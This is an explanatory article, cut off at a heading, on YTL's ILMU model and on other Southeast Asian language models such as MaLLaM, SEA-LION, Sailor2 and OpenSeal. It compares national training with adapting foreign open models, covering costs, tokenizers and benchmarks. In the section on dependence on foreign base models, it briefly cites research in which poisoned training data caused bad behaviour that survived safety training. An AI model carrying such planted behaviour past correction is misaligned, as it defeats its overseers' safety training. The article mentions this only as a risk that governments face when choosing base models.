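# YTL's ILMU and other Southeast Asian language models

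## ILMU and the case for a national model

ILMU is a large language model that its makers present as Malaysia's own. YTL AI Labs develops it with Universiti Malaya, a public university in Kuala Lumpur. The company is a unit of YTL Power International, which belongs to the conglomerate YTL Corporation. The name abbreviates *Intelek Luhur Malaysia Untukmu*, roughly "noble Malaysian intellect for you", and *ilmu* is also the Malay word for knowledge. In its launch announcement, *YTL AI Labs Launches ILMU* (2025), YTL Power described a multimodal model that handles voice and images as well as text. It claimed the model was fluent in Malay (the national language, also called Bahasa Melayu or Bahasa Malaysia), the Malaysian English known as Manglish, and dialects such as Kelantanese.

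Speakers of Malay and its neighbouring languages could use a model built from scratch in their own country, a published foreign model adapted to their languages, such as AI Singapore's SEA-LION, or a general-purpose assistant from an American or Chinese company. ILMU's makers say they built it from scratch.

### How developers build a language model

A low-resource language has little digital text and few datasets compared with English or Chinese. Chan Chee Seng, the computer scientist who led Universiti Malaya's team, classed Malay as low-resource in w.media's interview *ILMU* (2025). He said the quality and relevance of the text are as much of a problem as the amount.

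A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that others can adapt to particular uses. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts, usually billions of them. Most of the adjusting happens in pre-training. The model goes through text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and learns to predict the next. In mathematical terms, the model gives a passage of *T* tokens the probability

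P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}),

and training shifts the parameters so that real text becomes more probable.

Training from scratch means starting this process from random parameters, without anything another model has learned. The builders may still copy a published network design, since a design holds no learned knowledge. Continued pre-training starts from an existing foundation model and trains it on new text, for example in Malay. This is much cheaper, and the resulting model keeps much of what the original had learned, along with some of its tendencies. In both cases, post-training comes last. Developers use sample requests and answers, among other methods, to teach the model to follow instructions and behave as they intend. Company announcements often speak of "fine-tuning", a loose term for further training of an existing model.

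Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, run the model and examine its internals. The owner of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers, and outsiders see only the answers the model returns through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests.

### From student project to product line

Chan traces ILMU to early 2023, when three final-year students at Universiti Malaya set out to study ChatGPT, then a few months old. They were interested in hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently. By late that year, Chan says, the work had become a national initiative led by YTL AI Labs.

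The first public version, ILMU 0.1, appeared in December 2024 at the unveiling of the government's National AI Office. The Star's *YTL Power unveils Ilmu 0.1, Malaysia’s first LLM* reported the company's claim that the model had passed the Malay papers of two national school examinations. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim launched the full model in August 2025 at the ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit. Businesses could buy API access immediately, and Wong's *ILMU* (2025) gave 16 September, Malaysia Day, as the start of early access to ILMUchat, the public chatbot. YTL named twelve launch partners, including the digital bank Ryt Bank and the broadcaster Astro. YTL and the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation, a government agency, also offered RM5 million in free API credits for companies to build on ILMU.

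ILMUchat reached public beta in March 2026. Law (2026), in *YTL Labs ILMUchat Beta Is Now Live*, tried it and found a free service much like ChatGPT, open to anyone with an email address. It accepted files and images and tended to put the topics users asked about in a Malaysian context. In June the mobile operator Yes (2026), also part of the YTL group, announced that its subscribers would get the paid tier, ILMUchat Pro, free. Others pay RM50 a month or use a free Basic plan that limits some features, such as making slides, posters and small apps. The announcement's figure of more than 3 million people includes everyone who can get the chatbot through Yes, whether or not they use it.

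The state has since begun distributing ILMUchat too. *100,000 anak muda berpeluang akses ILMUchat Pro percuma* (Alif, 2026) described an offer of three free months of ILMUchat Pro to 100,000 Malaysians aged 18 to 30. To qualify, they must complete set modules of AI Untuk Rakyat ("AI for the People"), a training programme the Digital Ministry runs with YTL AI Labs and the company MyDIGITAL Corporation, and then verify their identity with the national digital ID. The offer is worth RM15 million at list price. In October, *100,000 lagi langganan AI percuma untuk anak muda* (Abd. Halim, 2026) reported that, after an encouraging response, young people would get another 100,000 free AI subscriptions.

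YTL AI Labs also launched ILMUcode, a programming assistant that explains, debugs and helps write software, on 2 October 2026, and students at Universiti Malaya received RM300 in credits for it. Cikgu ILMU (*cikgu* means teacher) followed in November. *YTL’s Cikgu ILMU helps parents break down schoolwork, says executive director* (Busst, 2026) describes it as a free tool that parents can use to turn schoolwork into step-by-step explanations that follow the Malaysian curriculum. It also makes printable study guides, so that a child can revise without talking to a chatbot.

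So ILMU is national in that ministers launch it and a ministry's programme hands out subscriptions, but a listed company owns and sells it.

### What YTL has made public

YTL has been clear about access and prices but has disclosed much less about the model itself. Neither the launch announcement nor Chan's interview includes a parameter count, a description of its architecture, the number of training tokens or the share of them in Malay.

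Chan said the team used publicly available text, collections licensed from third parties, and Malaysian educational, cultural and government material. His examples include school subjects, *hikayat* (classical prose tales), colloquial marketplace Malay and the formal Malay of the royal court. Pictures of local food and landmarks taught the model to recognise them, and recordings covered Malaysian accents and switching languages mid-sentence. The team generated synthetic text, under human guidance, for topics that had too little. Without amounts, outsiders cannot tell how much of the training data was court Malay.

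ILMU's cost is also unknown. Reports of the launch often mention RM20 billion alongside ILMU, but The Exchange Asia's *YTL Power Unveils Ilmu, Malaysia’s First Locally Developed Large Language Model* (2025) made clear that this sum covers all of YTL Power's investment in AI, including a 500-megawatt data centre in Johor and a supercomputer. The company did not give a separate figure for ILMU.

Chan summed up the policy as "open where possible, closed where necessary." ILMU itself stays behind what Chan called a closed API, but YTL AI Labs has helped produce open resources that are useful to other developers. With Universiti Malaya, it made MalayMMLU, a test of Malaysian school questions in Malay. In September 2026, it released a dataset called Nemotron-Personas-Malaysia with the American chipmaker Nvidia. *YTL AI Labs lancar dataset 1.35 juta persona sintetik Malaysia* (Aisyah, 2026) describes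 the dataset as 1.35 million synthetic personas, invented people meant to reflect the diversity of the population.

### The argument for building at home

Chan told w.media that every country should pursue its own model because "language, culture, and values are not universal". He thinks a model trained mostly on English, Chinese or French will never fully capture the nuances of Malay, Manglish or a multicultural society. He accepts that global models may have far more raw data, but says ILMU has the "right data" for Malaysia. He also cites sovereignty over data, since ILMU runs on machines in Malaysia under Malaysian ownership, and the training of people. He said more than 100 people took part in some way, including the schoolteachers who marked the model's examination papers.

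Yeoh Seok Hong, managing director of YTL Power, bases his case more on the risk of dependence. Astro Awani's *AI* (2026) carried his fullest statement, from July 2026, in Malay. He says the real question for a country is whether it will only use AI that others have developed or build the capacity to develop, run and control AI to suit its own needs. He divides that capacity into five layers, each of which can make a country dependent: energy, data centres, cloud computing, models and applications. A power failure can set back model training by days. A data centre's location determines whose rules govern the hardware. Most countries and companies rent their cloud computing from a handful of global providers. If a foreign company develops and governs a model, the model's behaviour and limits will reflect that company's priorities, and the company will usually serve a global public first and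 adjust for local markets later. Yeoh counts Malaysia among the few countries with home-grown capability in all five layers.

He has a commercial interest in this argument, since the YTL group has a data centre, a cloud service, a model and a mobile operator, and his list of what a nation needs closely resembles what the group sells. He could still be right, and the parts of his argument should be considered separately because they require different things.

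Keeping data in the country requires local servers, but a customer worried about where the data goes gets the same protection whether the model running on them is domestic or foreign. In April 2026, for example, YTL AI Labs (2026) introduced ILMU Claw, a service for building AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as managing email with little supervision. The company promoted it by saying that many teams had previously had to send sensitive data through foreign infrastructure. ILMU Claw runs on ILMU-Nemo-Nano, a model that YTL developed with Nvidia.

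Control over behaviour is a stronger reason to want a national model. Anyone who uses a foreign model through an API has to accept its owner's changes and withdrawals. But a developer can download an open-weight model, retrain it and keep running it without asking anyone, so control is a better argument against relying on an API than against adapting an existing model. Only the claim about language and culture directly supports training from scratch, and only if an adapted model retains something foreign that further training in Malay cannot remove.

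Strict independence from foreign suppliers would cover chips as well as models. In 2025 YTL Power, in partnership with Nvidia, completed a data centre in Johor that runs on Nvidia processors. TechNode Global quoted the company's promise that the new cloud and its "Malaysian-developed and owned" model would bring "true Sovereign AI". The term usually means AI whose data, computers and models a country controls itself, but speakers differ on how much control it requires. The Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) also uses it. Pandaily's *Zhipu Advances Malaysia’s Sovereign AI Initiative* (2026) reported that a Malaysian national platform for government, business and schools had gone live on Zhipu's open models, with a security design that puts sovereignty first. By that standard, a country can have sovereign AI without training its own model.

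### The dispute over ILMU's origin

Chan told w.media that ILMU "was built from scratch as a foundation model" and is not a fine-tuned version of someone else's. He gave one figure in support, saying the team trained it on well over 100 GPU nodes. A node is a machine that holds several GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic of AI training.

Earlier the same month, before ILMUchat had opened to anyone, Nooraini Yusoff, an AI specialist at Universiti Malaysia Kelantan, told The Sun that outsiders could not check the developers' claims. "We don't know how it was built," she said. Nor did they know what data went into it, or if it was original rather than an existing system adapted with Malaysian material. Yasir Mohd Mustafah of the International Islamic University Malaysia also found the claims hard to validate without more transparency. Nooraini worried about the effect of secrecy on a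 young field, though she did not accuse anyone of passing off a borrowed model. If the product disappointed, she thought, investors might leave and researchers might move to foreign projects, and a lack of rigour could stall the growth of a real research culture.

Chan's figure does not resolve her objection. It omits the type of chip and the length of the training run, and the amount of computation depends on both. More importantly, a company could use 100 nodes either to train a new model or to continue training an existing one, so the figure does not show which happened. Better evidence would be a technical report describing the network's design, its tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), the composition of the data and the record of the training run. Publishing the weights would help more, since outsiders could then compare them with those of known open models. For now,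 the claim rests on the word of the academic who led the university's side of the work. He was in a position to know but had an interest in the answer, and none of the evidence here contradicts him on the model of August 2025. His statement does not cover everything that has carried the ILMU name since.

YTL has been open about the base of one later model, ILMU-Nemo-30B, which it announced in March 2026. The model uses Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models, and the "30B" in its name refers to its 30 billion parameters. The Star's *YTL AI Labs partners Nvidia to boost Malaysia’s AI capabilities with Ilmu-Nemo-30B* (2026) reported that the company described it as "fine-tuned on Malaysian local datasets" and suited to agents. According to Kamil (2026), in *YTL AI Labs, NVIDIA Partner For New AI Model*, research engineers from Nvidia and YTL trained it together on data held in the YTL AI Cloud.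 Customers use it through YTL's API, and YTL presents it as a complement to the flagship ILMU.

ILMU-Nemo-30B shows that YTL, the leading advocate of a national model, found an adapted model good enough to sell under the ILMU name and market as sovereign. It doesn't prove that the flagship is also an adaptation. A company can train one model from scratch and adapt another, and YTL's openness about Nemotron is, if anything, a small point in its favour.

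It is less clear which model runs ILMUcode. SoyaCincau's *YTL AI Labs launches ILMUcode, an AI coding tool for Malaysians* (2026) is tagged "Z.ai", and Zhipu has a presence in Malaysia through the national platform and a training laboratory. But Pandaily's report on those ventures does not mention YTL, and the tag could just as easily refer to a partner or competitor as to a supplier. This is too little to identify the model, so ILMUcode is not evidence for or against the claim of home-grown technology.

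### MaLLaM and the claim to be first

Newspapers have called ILMU Malaysia's first large language model since version 0.1. At the 2025 launch, YTL Power more narrowly called it "Malaysia's first multimodal large language model". The word "multimodal" is needed because the Malaysian company Mesolitica had released MaLLaM (Malaysia Large Language Model), a family of text models trained from scratch, in January 2024, eleven months before ILMU 0.1. Chan credits Mesolitica as a pioneer that showed Malaysians could build such models independently, and Mesolitica was one of ILMU's twelve launch partners.

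MaLLaM is also far better documented than the other model. *MaLLaM* (Zolkepli, Razak and colleagues, 2024) describes three models, with 1.1, 3 and 5 billion parameters, each trained on one pass through 349 gigabytes of text, or about 90 billion tokens. The shares below are calculated from the paper's breakdown of that text.

| Source of training text | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 41.0 | 45% |
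| Malaysian public text, after removal of duplicates | 31.7 | 35% |
| Malay web pages from MADLAD-400, a multilingual collection | 15.0 | 17% |
| Synthetic instructions and answers | 1.6 | 2% |
| Malaysian journals and research papers | 1.1 | 1% |

Programming code is therefore the largest part of the training data for a model made for Malaysia. Developers want a model that can program, and code is plentiful, but its share also gives some idea of what "low-resource" means in practice. The team collected Malay Wikipedia, part of which was converted into Jawi, the Arabic-based script for Malay; dictionary entries and articles from the national language agency; government documents; news; forum threads; tweets; and transcripts of YouTube videos. All of the text other than code still came to less than 50 billion tokens.

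The team also trained its own tokenizer. Tokenizers designed mainly for English tend to split Malay words into many fragments, called tokens. Each token requires computation and uses up part of the limited length of text a model can take in at once. On a set of Malaysian chat data, MaLLaM's tokenizer used up to 43 per cent fewer tokens than those of the foreign open models Llama 2 and Mistral.

The network uses the published design of Mistral, a French company's model, but its parameters were random at the start of training. The team used 80 Nvidia A100 processors in ten nodes of eight, with 40 for the largest model and 20 for each of the others. The 5-billion-parameter run became unstable, so the team went back to earlier saved copies and cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) by 30 per cent until the run settled. Some processors also failed. All of this is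 in the paper, and the team released the models, the cleaned text and the code that prepared it for anyone to download. Nooraini's question about ILMU hardly applies to MaLLaM.

MaLLaM, however, does poorly on Yeoh's five layers. Its makers trained it on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, with support from an Nvidia programme for start-ups. ILMU-Nemo-30B is close to the reverse, a foreign model trained further and run on Malaysian machines. Whether either counts as "sovereign" depends on which layer one cares about.

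Zolkepli and colleagues also make the most direct argument for starting from scratch. They contend that English-based models adapted to Malay "still carry traces of English nuances", and that only a model without that ancestry can be fully suited to the language. They tried to compare MaLLaM fairly with Malaysian Mistral, an adapted model, by post-training both on the same chat data, and judged MaLLaM competitive. This does not show that English ancestry does harm, and the two models differ in more than ancestry, since Malaysian Mistral also builds on the original Mistral's pre-training.

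Training a model on Malaysian text also does not guarantee that it will get basic facts about Malaysia right. In one of the paper's sample conversations, a user asks the smallest MaLLaM model about KWSP, the state-run retirement fund familiar to every salaried worker in the country. The model replies in fluent, suitably colloquial Malay that KWSP is a company offering savings accounts, insurance and home loans.

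## SEA-LION, Sailor and the case for adapting open models

MaLLaM's developers had about 90 billion tokens of training text. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Nano, one of its smaller open-weight models, on about 25 trillion tokens, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). That is nearly 280 times as much. Much of what a model learns from that text, such as arithmetic, programming and general science, is useful in any country. A country that trains a model from scratch has to pay to teach it all of this again before getting to its own languages.

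A small country that adapts an open-weight model can spend its money on that last part. If it publishes the result, its neighbours benefit too, especially where they share a language, as Malaysia, Brunei and Singapore share Malay. Adaptation may also produce a better model. *OPENSEAL* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026) cites earlier research in which continued pre-training beat training from scratch.

AI Singapore, a national programme at the National University of Singapore, trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch and has adapted other developers' models ever since.

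### Changing the base model

SEA-LION stands for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network. The first version, from late 2023, came in two sizes, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Computer Weekly's *Sea-Lion explained* traced the decision to build from scratch largely to copyright. Leslie Teo, who runs AI Singapore's products, wanted a model that people could use without legal risk, and Meta had not disclosed the data behind Llama 2, the obvious alternative. Teo also expected better results from training data that was 13 per cent Southeast Asian text, compared with 0.5 per cent for Llama 2.

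The model card for the 7-billion-parameter version of AI Singapore's SEA-LION lists 980 billion training tokens, of which 58 per cent came from English web pages. Malay accounted for 0.3 per cent, or 2.9 billion tokens, about a fifth of what MaLLaM's developers took from a single web collection. Training ran for 22 days on 256 Nvidia A100 processors, or about 135,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor working for one hour).

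Singapore's National Research Foundation funds SEA-LION. *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (Tan, 2025) describes it as one of two national language models under a S$70 million government programme.

| SEA-LION version | Period | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2023 | None; trained from scratch |
| 2 | 2024 | Llama 3 (Meta) |
| 3 and 3.5 | 2024–25 | Llama 3.1 (Meta), Gemma 2 (Google) |
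| 4 | 2025–26 | Gemma 3 (Google), Qwen3 (Alibaba), Apertus (Swiss universities) |
| 4.5 | May 2026 | Qwen3.6 (Alibaba), Gemma 4 (Google) |
| 4.8 | September 2026 | Nemotron 3 (Nvidia) |

LLM Reference's *AI Singapore*, an entry in an online model catalogue, also lists a version 5, built on Qwen and Nemotron and dated 18 November 2026.

AI Singapore was already using Google's models alongside Meta's when the Qwen variant of version 4 appeared, and it has continued to use them alongside Alibaba's. The press nonetheless treated the variant as a change of allegiance, as in TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). AI Singapore's stated reasons for choosing a base model are mostly technical. For version 3, William Tjhi of AI Singapore said in Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* that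 Gemma's tokenizer suited the region's languages better than other models' did. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, and TechNode reported that the partners added 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages.

Version 3 shows fairly cleanly what adaptation adds. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-LION*, continued the pre-training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma on 200 billion tokens, 55 per cent of them in regional languages (counting Chinese), 25 per cent in English and 20 per cent code. The English was there to limit catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Continued pre-training alone raised the average score on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's test suite for Southeast Asian languages, by 6 points for Llama and 7 for Gemma. After post-training, the Llama version scored 61.8,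 against 41.5 for Meta's own chat model, and the Gemma version scored 69.4, against 55.3 for Google's. Both also scored slightly higher than the originals on a set of English tests.

### The version 4.8 recipe

For version 4.8, AI Singapore adapted two Nemotron 3 models, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, in which many layers have a small routing network that sends each token to only a few of the layer's sub-networks, or experts. The smaller model therefore uses only about 3 billion parameters per token and the larger about 12 billion, which reduces the computation needed to train and run them.

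The first stage was continued pre-training, on 150 billion tokens for the smaller model and 33.5 billion for the larger. The team relied less than usual on ordinary web pages and more on questions and answers, worked reasoning, code and translations. It gave each source a sampling weight, which sets how often training draws on it. Instruction data in Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Tamil and Vietnamese got a weight of 10 per language. Each dataset of code, mathematics, science or general reasoning got a weight of 2.5, to preserve abilities that Nvidia had trained into the models.

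The translations, which pair a sentence in a regional language with its English equivalent, got weights of 2 or less. The order alternates, so the model sometimes has to produce English from Malay and sometimes the reverse. The aim is to connect the new language to what the model already represents in English, so it does not have to learn each language separately.

Developers usually end pre-training by reducing the learning rate almost to zero, which lets the parameters settle. AI Singapore skipped that step because it wanted the models to remain easy to change in the second stage, post-training.

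That stage relied mainly on on-policy distillation. In ordinary distillation, a large "teacher" model writes answers and a smaller "student" learns to imitate them. The student then trains only on good answers and gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In the on-policy version, the steps are:

1. The student writes its own answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes that answer and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the tokens that could come next.
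3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

The measure of disagreement is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *q*(*v*) is the student's probability for a token *v* and *p*(*v*) is the teacher's, the divergence at one position is

D(q‖p) = Σᵥ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)].

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, that token adds 0.6 × log 60, or about 2.5, to the total. If the probabilities are reversed, it contributes almost nothing. So this measure mainly penalizes the student for producing tokens to which the teacher gives a low probability. To reduce computation, the team compared only the teacher's most probable tokens.

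The teacher for both models was Nvidia's largest Nemotron 3 model, which has 550 billion parameters. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the company released the model's weights and training data. AI Singapore ran about 3,000 simulated tasks at a time, from simple instructions to debates between several personas, all using the current version of the student. It also mixed in conventional sample answers, in equal proportions across the languages. At the end, it merged each student's parameters with those of a finished Nvidia model of the same size.

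As far as AI Singapore has described it, the teacher model had no special training in the region's languages. If it is weak in a language, its probabilities may be unreliable for training the student model.

### The cost of adaptation

Continued pre-training used 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs for 114 hours for the smaller model and 187 hours for the larger, or about 3,700 and 6,000 GPU-hours. The first stage of post-training added roughly 900 GPU-hours for the smaller model (72 GPUs for 12 hours) and 2,700 for the larger (112 GPUs for 24 hours). The first 7-billion-parameter SEA-LION took 135,000 GPU-hours, though on A100s, which do only about a third as much arithmetic per second as H200s.

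Nguyen and colleagues put the commercial price of 1,440 H200-hours at just under US$12,000. At that rate, the two runs of continued pre-training would cost about US$30,000 and US$50,000. These figures exclude salaries, data collection and failed experiments, which probably cost far more.

By the same arithmetic, AI Singapore would need around 610,000 GPU-hours, or roughly US$5 million, to train the smaller model from scratch on 25 trillion tokens at the same speed. A S$70 million programme could afford that once, so cost alone may not prevent a small country from training a modern model of this size. But the country would also have to assemble 25 trillion tokens of good text and hire people who could manage the run. AI Singapore has also moved to newer base models about once a year, which adaptation lets it do for the price of a car.

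### The tokenizer problem

The main weakness AI Singapore acknowledges in version 4.8 is that it left Nemotron's tokenizer unchanged. This tokenizer splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many tokens as the earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. A billion training tokens of Tamil therefore contain only about as much text as 200 million would have before, and the model's input limit allows only about a fifth as much Tamil as it would with the earlier tokenizer.

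More training data does not fix this, because the tokenizer splits every additional sentence into the same kinds of fragments. Developers can add whole words or syllables to the vocabulary, but each new token needs its own parameters in the model's input and output layers. These parameters start untrained and can disrupt the trained ones. AI Singapore left the problem for later work. A team that trains from scratch, as AI Singapore did in 2023 and Mesolitica did with MaLLaM, can avoid the problem by designing the tokenizer first.

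The SEA-HELM results from September 2026 show both how much adaptation helped and what it left undone.

| Language | Nemotron 3, 30B | SEA-LION v4.8, 30B | Nemotron 3, 120B | SEA-LION v4.8, 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 3.2 | 10.6 | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Tamil | 22.5 | 33.1 | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Thai | 62.9 | 62.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Vietnamese | 60.7 | 64.9 | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Indonesian | 65.4 | 65.9 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
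| Average of all seven languages | 46.9 | 51.6 | 49.3 | 63.4 |

Burmese and Tamil account for about three-fifths of the larger model's total gain, yet they remain its two weakest languages. The smaller model is still very weak in Burmese. Its score for following instructions rose from 15 to 53, but its scores for understanding the language and for Burmese culture stayed at zero, which on SEA-HELM means no better than guessing. The Thai score fell slightly.

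AI Singapore attributes the weakness in Burmese and Tamil partly to the tokenizer. This is plausible, but the scores cannot prove it, since both languages probably also had little text in Nvidia's original training and the team did not train a comparison model with a better tokenizer. The quantity of new text was not the only limit, because the larger model improved far more on less than a quarter of the tokens. Similarly, the Filipino score rose by 4 to 6 points even though the continued pre-training included no dedicated Filipino data. SEA-HELM does not cover Khmer or Lao, two of the languages that the tokenizer fragments most, so these results do not show how well version 4.8 handles them.

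### Sailor2 and OpenSeal

Sea AI Lab, also in Singapore, adapts Alibaba's models. It built its first Sailor family on Qwen1.5 (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Sailor*) and the second, Sailor2, on Qwen2.5 (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Sailor2*). The lab trained Sailor2 on about 500 billion tokens, 400 billion of them in 13 Southeast Asian languages, including Malay, Javanese and Ilocano. The other 100 billion were English and Chinese text like that already used to train Qwen2.5, included to prevent forgetting. The Sailor2 models have 1, 8 and 20 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to modify them and use them commercially.

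Before this training, the team added layers to the base models, taking the 7-billion-parameter Qwen to 8 billion parameters and the 14-billion one to 20 billion. The added layers could store new knowledge, so training would overwrite less of what the models had already learned.

The team also had to decide how much of each language to use. After cleaning, it had 475 billion tokens of Vietnamese and only 11 billion of Malay. It ran 1,000 trials of different mixtures on tiny, million-parameter models, and the best mixture cut Vietnamese to 102 billion tokens and repeated Malay text to reach 21 billion in the main stage. Dou and colleagues reported that, in the region's languages, the largest Sailor2 won half of its comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

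Ng and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter Sailor2 chat model. It averaged 43.1 on SEA-HELM, slightly below the 44.6 of Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model, even though its continued pre-training included 400 billion tokens of regional text. On the English tests it scored 16.4 to Qwen's 27.9, despite its extra layers. Sailor2 did better than Qwen in longer conversations in Indonesian, Vietnamese and Thai, but much worse at following exact instructions. AI Singapore wrote SEA-HELM and was comparing a rival's model with its own. The weakness could also come more from Sailor2's post-training than from its continued pre-training.

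OpenSeal took the idea of paired translations much further. Nguyen and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore, began with OLMo 2, an English-only model whose developers have published all their training data. They first trained a 1-billion-parameter version in five ways, using ordinary text in the new languages, translation pairs, or both in different orders. Pairs alone gave the best average result. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 34.7 billion tokens, about three-quarters from translation pairs and the rest from repeated English text. This run cost under US$12,000.

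On translation into English, OpenSeal scored 38.0 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The 8-billion-parameter Sailor2 scored 36.4 and SEA-LION 3.5 scored 32.0, though both had started from multilingual models and trained on several times as much new text. To check that the pairing was responsible for OpenSeal's result, the team replaced the regional half of each pair with unrelated text in the same language, and the score fell to 23.2.

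This is good evidence that training on translation pairs is an efficient way to teach translation. It is weaker evidence about other abilities, because the training examples had the same form as the translation test. On reasoning tests, OpenSeal mostly matched the other models, though Sailor2 clearly beat it on one. OpenSeal has had no post-training, so it is not yet ready for public use as an assistant. Given these results, AI Singapore's choice to use translation pairs as one of several ingredients looks sensible.

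### Dependence on foreign base models

The obvious objection to adapting other people's models is that the region stays dependent on them. Since version 2, nearly all of SEA-LION's base models have come from American or Chinese companies. Ho (2026), in *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market*, called Singapore one of the first battlegrounds where leading companies from the two countries are building their regional presence. A supplier gains influence when a national programme uses its technology, and Yeoh's warning that a foreign model reflects its owner's priorities applies to base models too.

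Nobody can take back open weights once someone has downloaded them, so a developer that builds on them can't be cut off from the model it already has. It could still fall behind, since a company that has published one model has no obligation to publish the next. AI Singapore's protection against this is that it can move its data and tests to another supplier's base model, as it has done several times. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges* lists more than a trillion tokens in regional languages among the resources the organisation has released since 2023.

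Developers also depend on foreign models for more than the base. In version 4.8, Nvidia supplied the starting model, the teacher and the model that AI Singapore merged in at the end. For version 4.5, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* (2026), a Qwen student learned from a larger Qwen. Some of the "local" training data also comes from foreign models. Gemma and Qwen generated 5 million of the 7.3 million sample requests and answers in the second round of version 3's post-training, and Sailor2's developers used GPT-4o to translate theirs from English. If a foreign model misrepresents Southeast Asia, such data is one way for those misrepresentations to survive adaptation.

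Nguyen and colleagues raise a more specific danger, citing an experiment in which harmful material in 0.1 per cent of a model's training data caused bad behaviour that persisted through later safety training. A government that adapts a model with undisclosed training data cannot rule out such contamination, whether deliberate or accidental. But this is a reason to choose a base model with published data, such as OLMo 2, and the same risk applies to a home-grown model whose owner keeps its data secret.

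Singapore's SEA-LION 4.8 and Malaysia's ILMU-Nemo-30B, from YTL, both build on Nvidia's Nemotron. AI Singapore has released the weights of all four version 4.8 models, two from the end of continued pre-training and two finished, so a Malaysian company could train them further on Malay. YTL, by contrast, offers ILMU-Nemo-30B through its API.

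## How well the models handle Malay

Malay speakers may not need a national or adapted model if the assistants that American and Chinese companies already sell handle Malay well enough. Governments could then concentrate on affordable, reliable access to those assistants. Zenobia Chan makes a good case for this view in The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026). She thinks Southeast Asia is unlikely to reproduce the whole chain from chips to models, and that trying may be a poor use of public money. She argues that price matters more than small differences in test scores for many public agencies and small companies. She expects many governments to combine American and Chinese technology instead of committing to one side.

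An agency can guard against the risks of relying on a foreign supplier by keeping a second supplier or a downloaded open-weight model ready, which should cost much less than training a national model. The risk usually raised is that the supplier could cut access, which is partly why Yeoh Seok Hong of YTL Power wants Malaysia to build its own capacity. He also wants that capacity so that the country can lead the region in AI, as Astro Awani reported. Zenobia Chan notes that a commercial decision, a cloud failure or an export restriction could make a model unavailable, and that countries that are neither adversaries nor priority markets may get new systems late or with features missing. An agency that has built its routines around one supplier may also find it too expensive to leave.

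Her argument for access depends partly on how well general-purpose models handle Malay. An affordable model that works well in English but poorly in Malay is still ineffective, especially in healthcare or public administration.

### What MalayMMLU measures

The best-known test is *MalayMMLU* (Poh, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which copies the format of an English test called MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). Its questions come from an online learning platform that most Malaysian schools use, where teachers upload practice questions with answers. The team removed questions with pictures, sound or video, questions in Arabic or Jawi script, and near-duplicates. People with university-level Malay then checked a random sample, and a professional linguist verified their work.

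That left 24,213 questions in 22 subjects, for pupils aged 7 to 17.

| Topic | Questions | Subjects include |
|---|---|---|
| Social science | 6,918 | History, geography, local studies |
| Language | 6,288 | Malay, including proverbs and classical Malay |
| Humanities | 4,395 | Islam, Quran and Sunnah, sports science |
| Others | 4,169 | Life skills, accounting, business, agriculture |
| Science and mathematics | 2,443 | Mathematics, biology, chemistry, computer science |

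One question, for pupils aged about 15, describes children putting their *duit raya* (gifts of money for Eid) in the bank and asks which proverb fits. The choices are "planting sugar cane on the edge of the lip", "little by little it becomes a hill" (the correct answer) and "like an eel returning to the mud". Other questions need no local knowledge. One asks for the probability that a number picked from 2 to 10 is a factor of 32, which any model that can read Malay and do school mathematics should get right.

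The model receives a short instruction in Malay to give only the answer, followed by the question and its options. For open-weight models, the main score depends on the first token of the answer, normally the option's letter. For closed models, the software matches the text of the reply. The score is the percentage of correct answers. Questions have two to five options, and random guessing scores 38 per cent, so a score of 42 per cent is only slightly better than guessing.

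In a 2024 comparison of 44 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o came first with a score of 85.0. The best open-weight model, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, scored 78.4, and the second version of Mesolitica's MaLLaM, with 5 billion parameters, scored 42.1. Adaptation to the region clearly helped some models. The 14-billion-parameter Sailor scored 72.3, against 60.5 for the Qwen1.5 model of the same size, and the gain was larger in Malay language (14 points) than in science and mathematics (8). But Google's Gemma 2, a newer general-purpose model with only 9 billion parameters, scored 72.5 without such adaptation.

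### ILMU's 87.2 per cent

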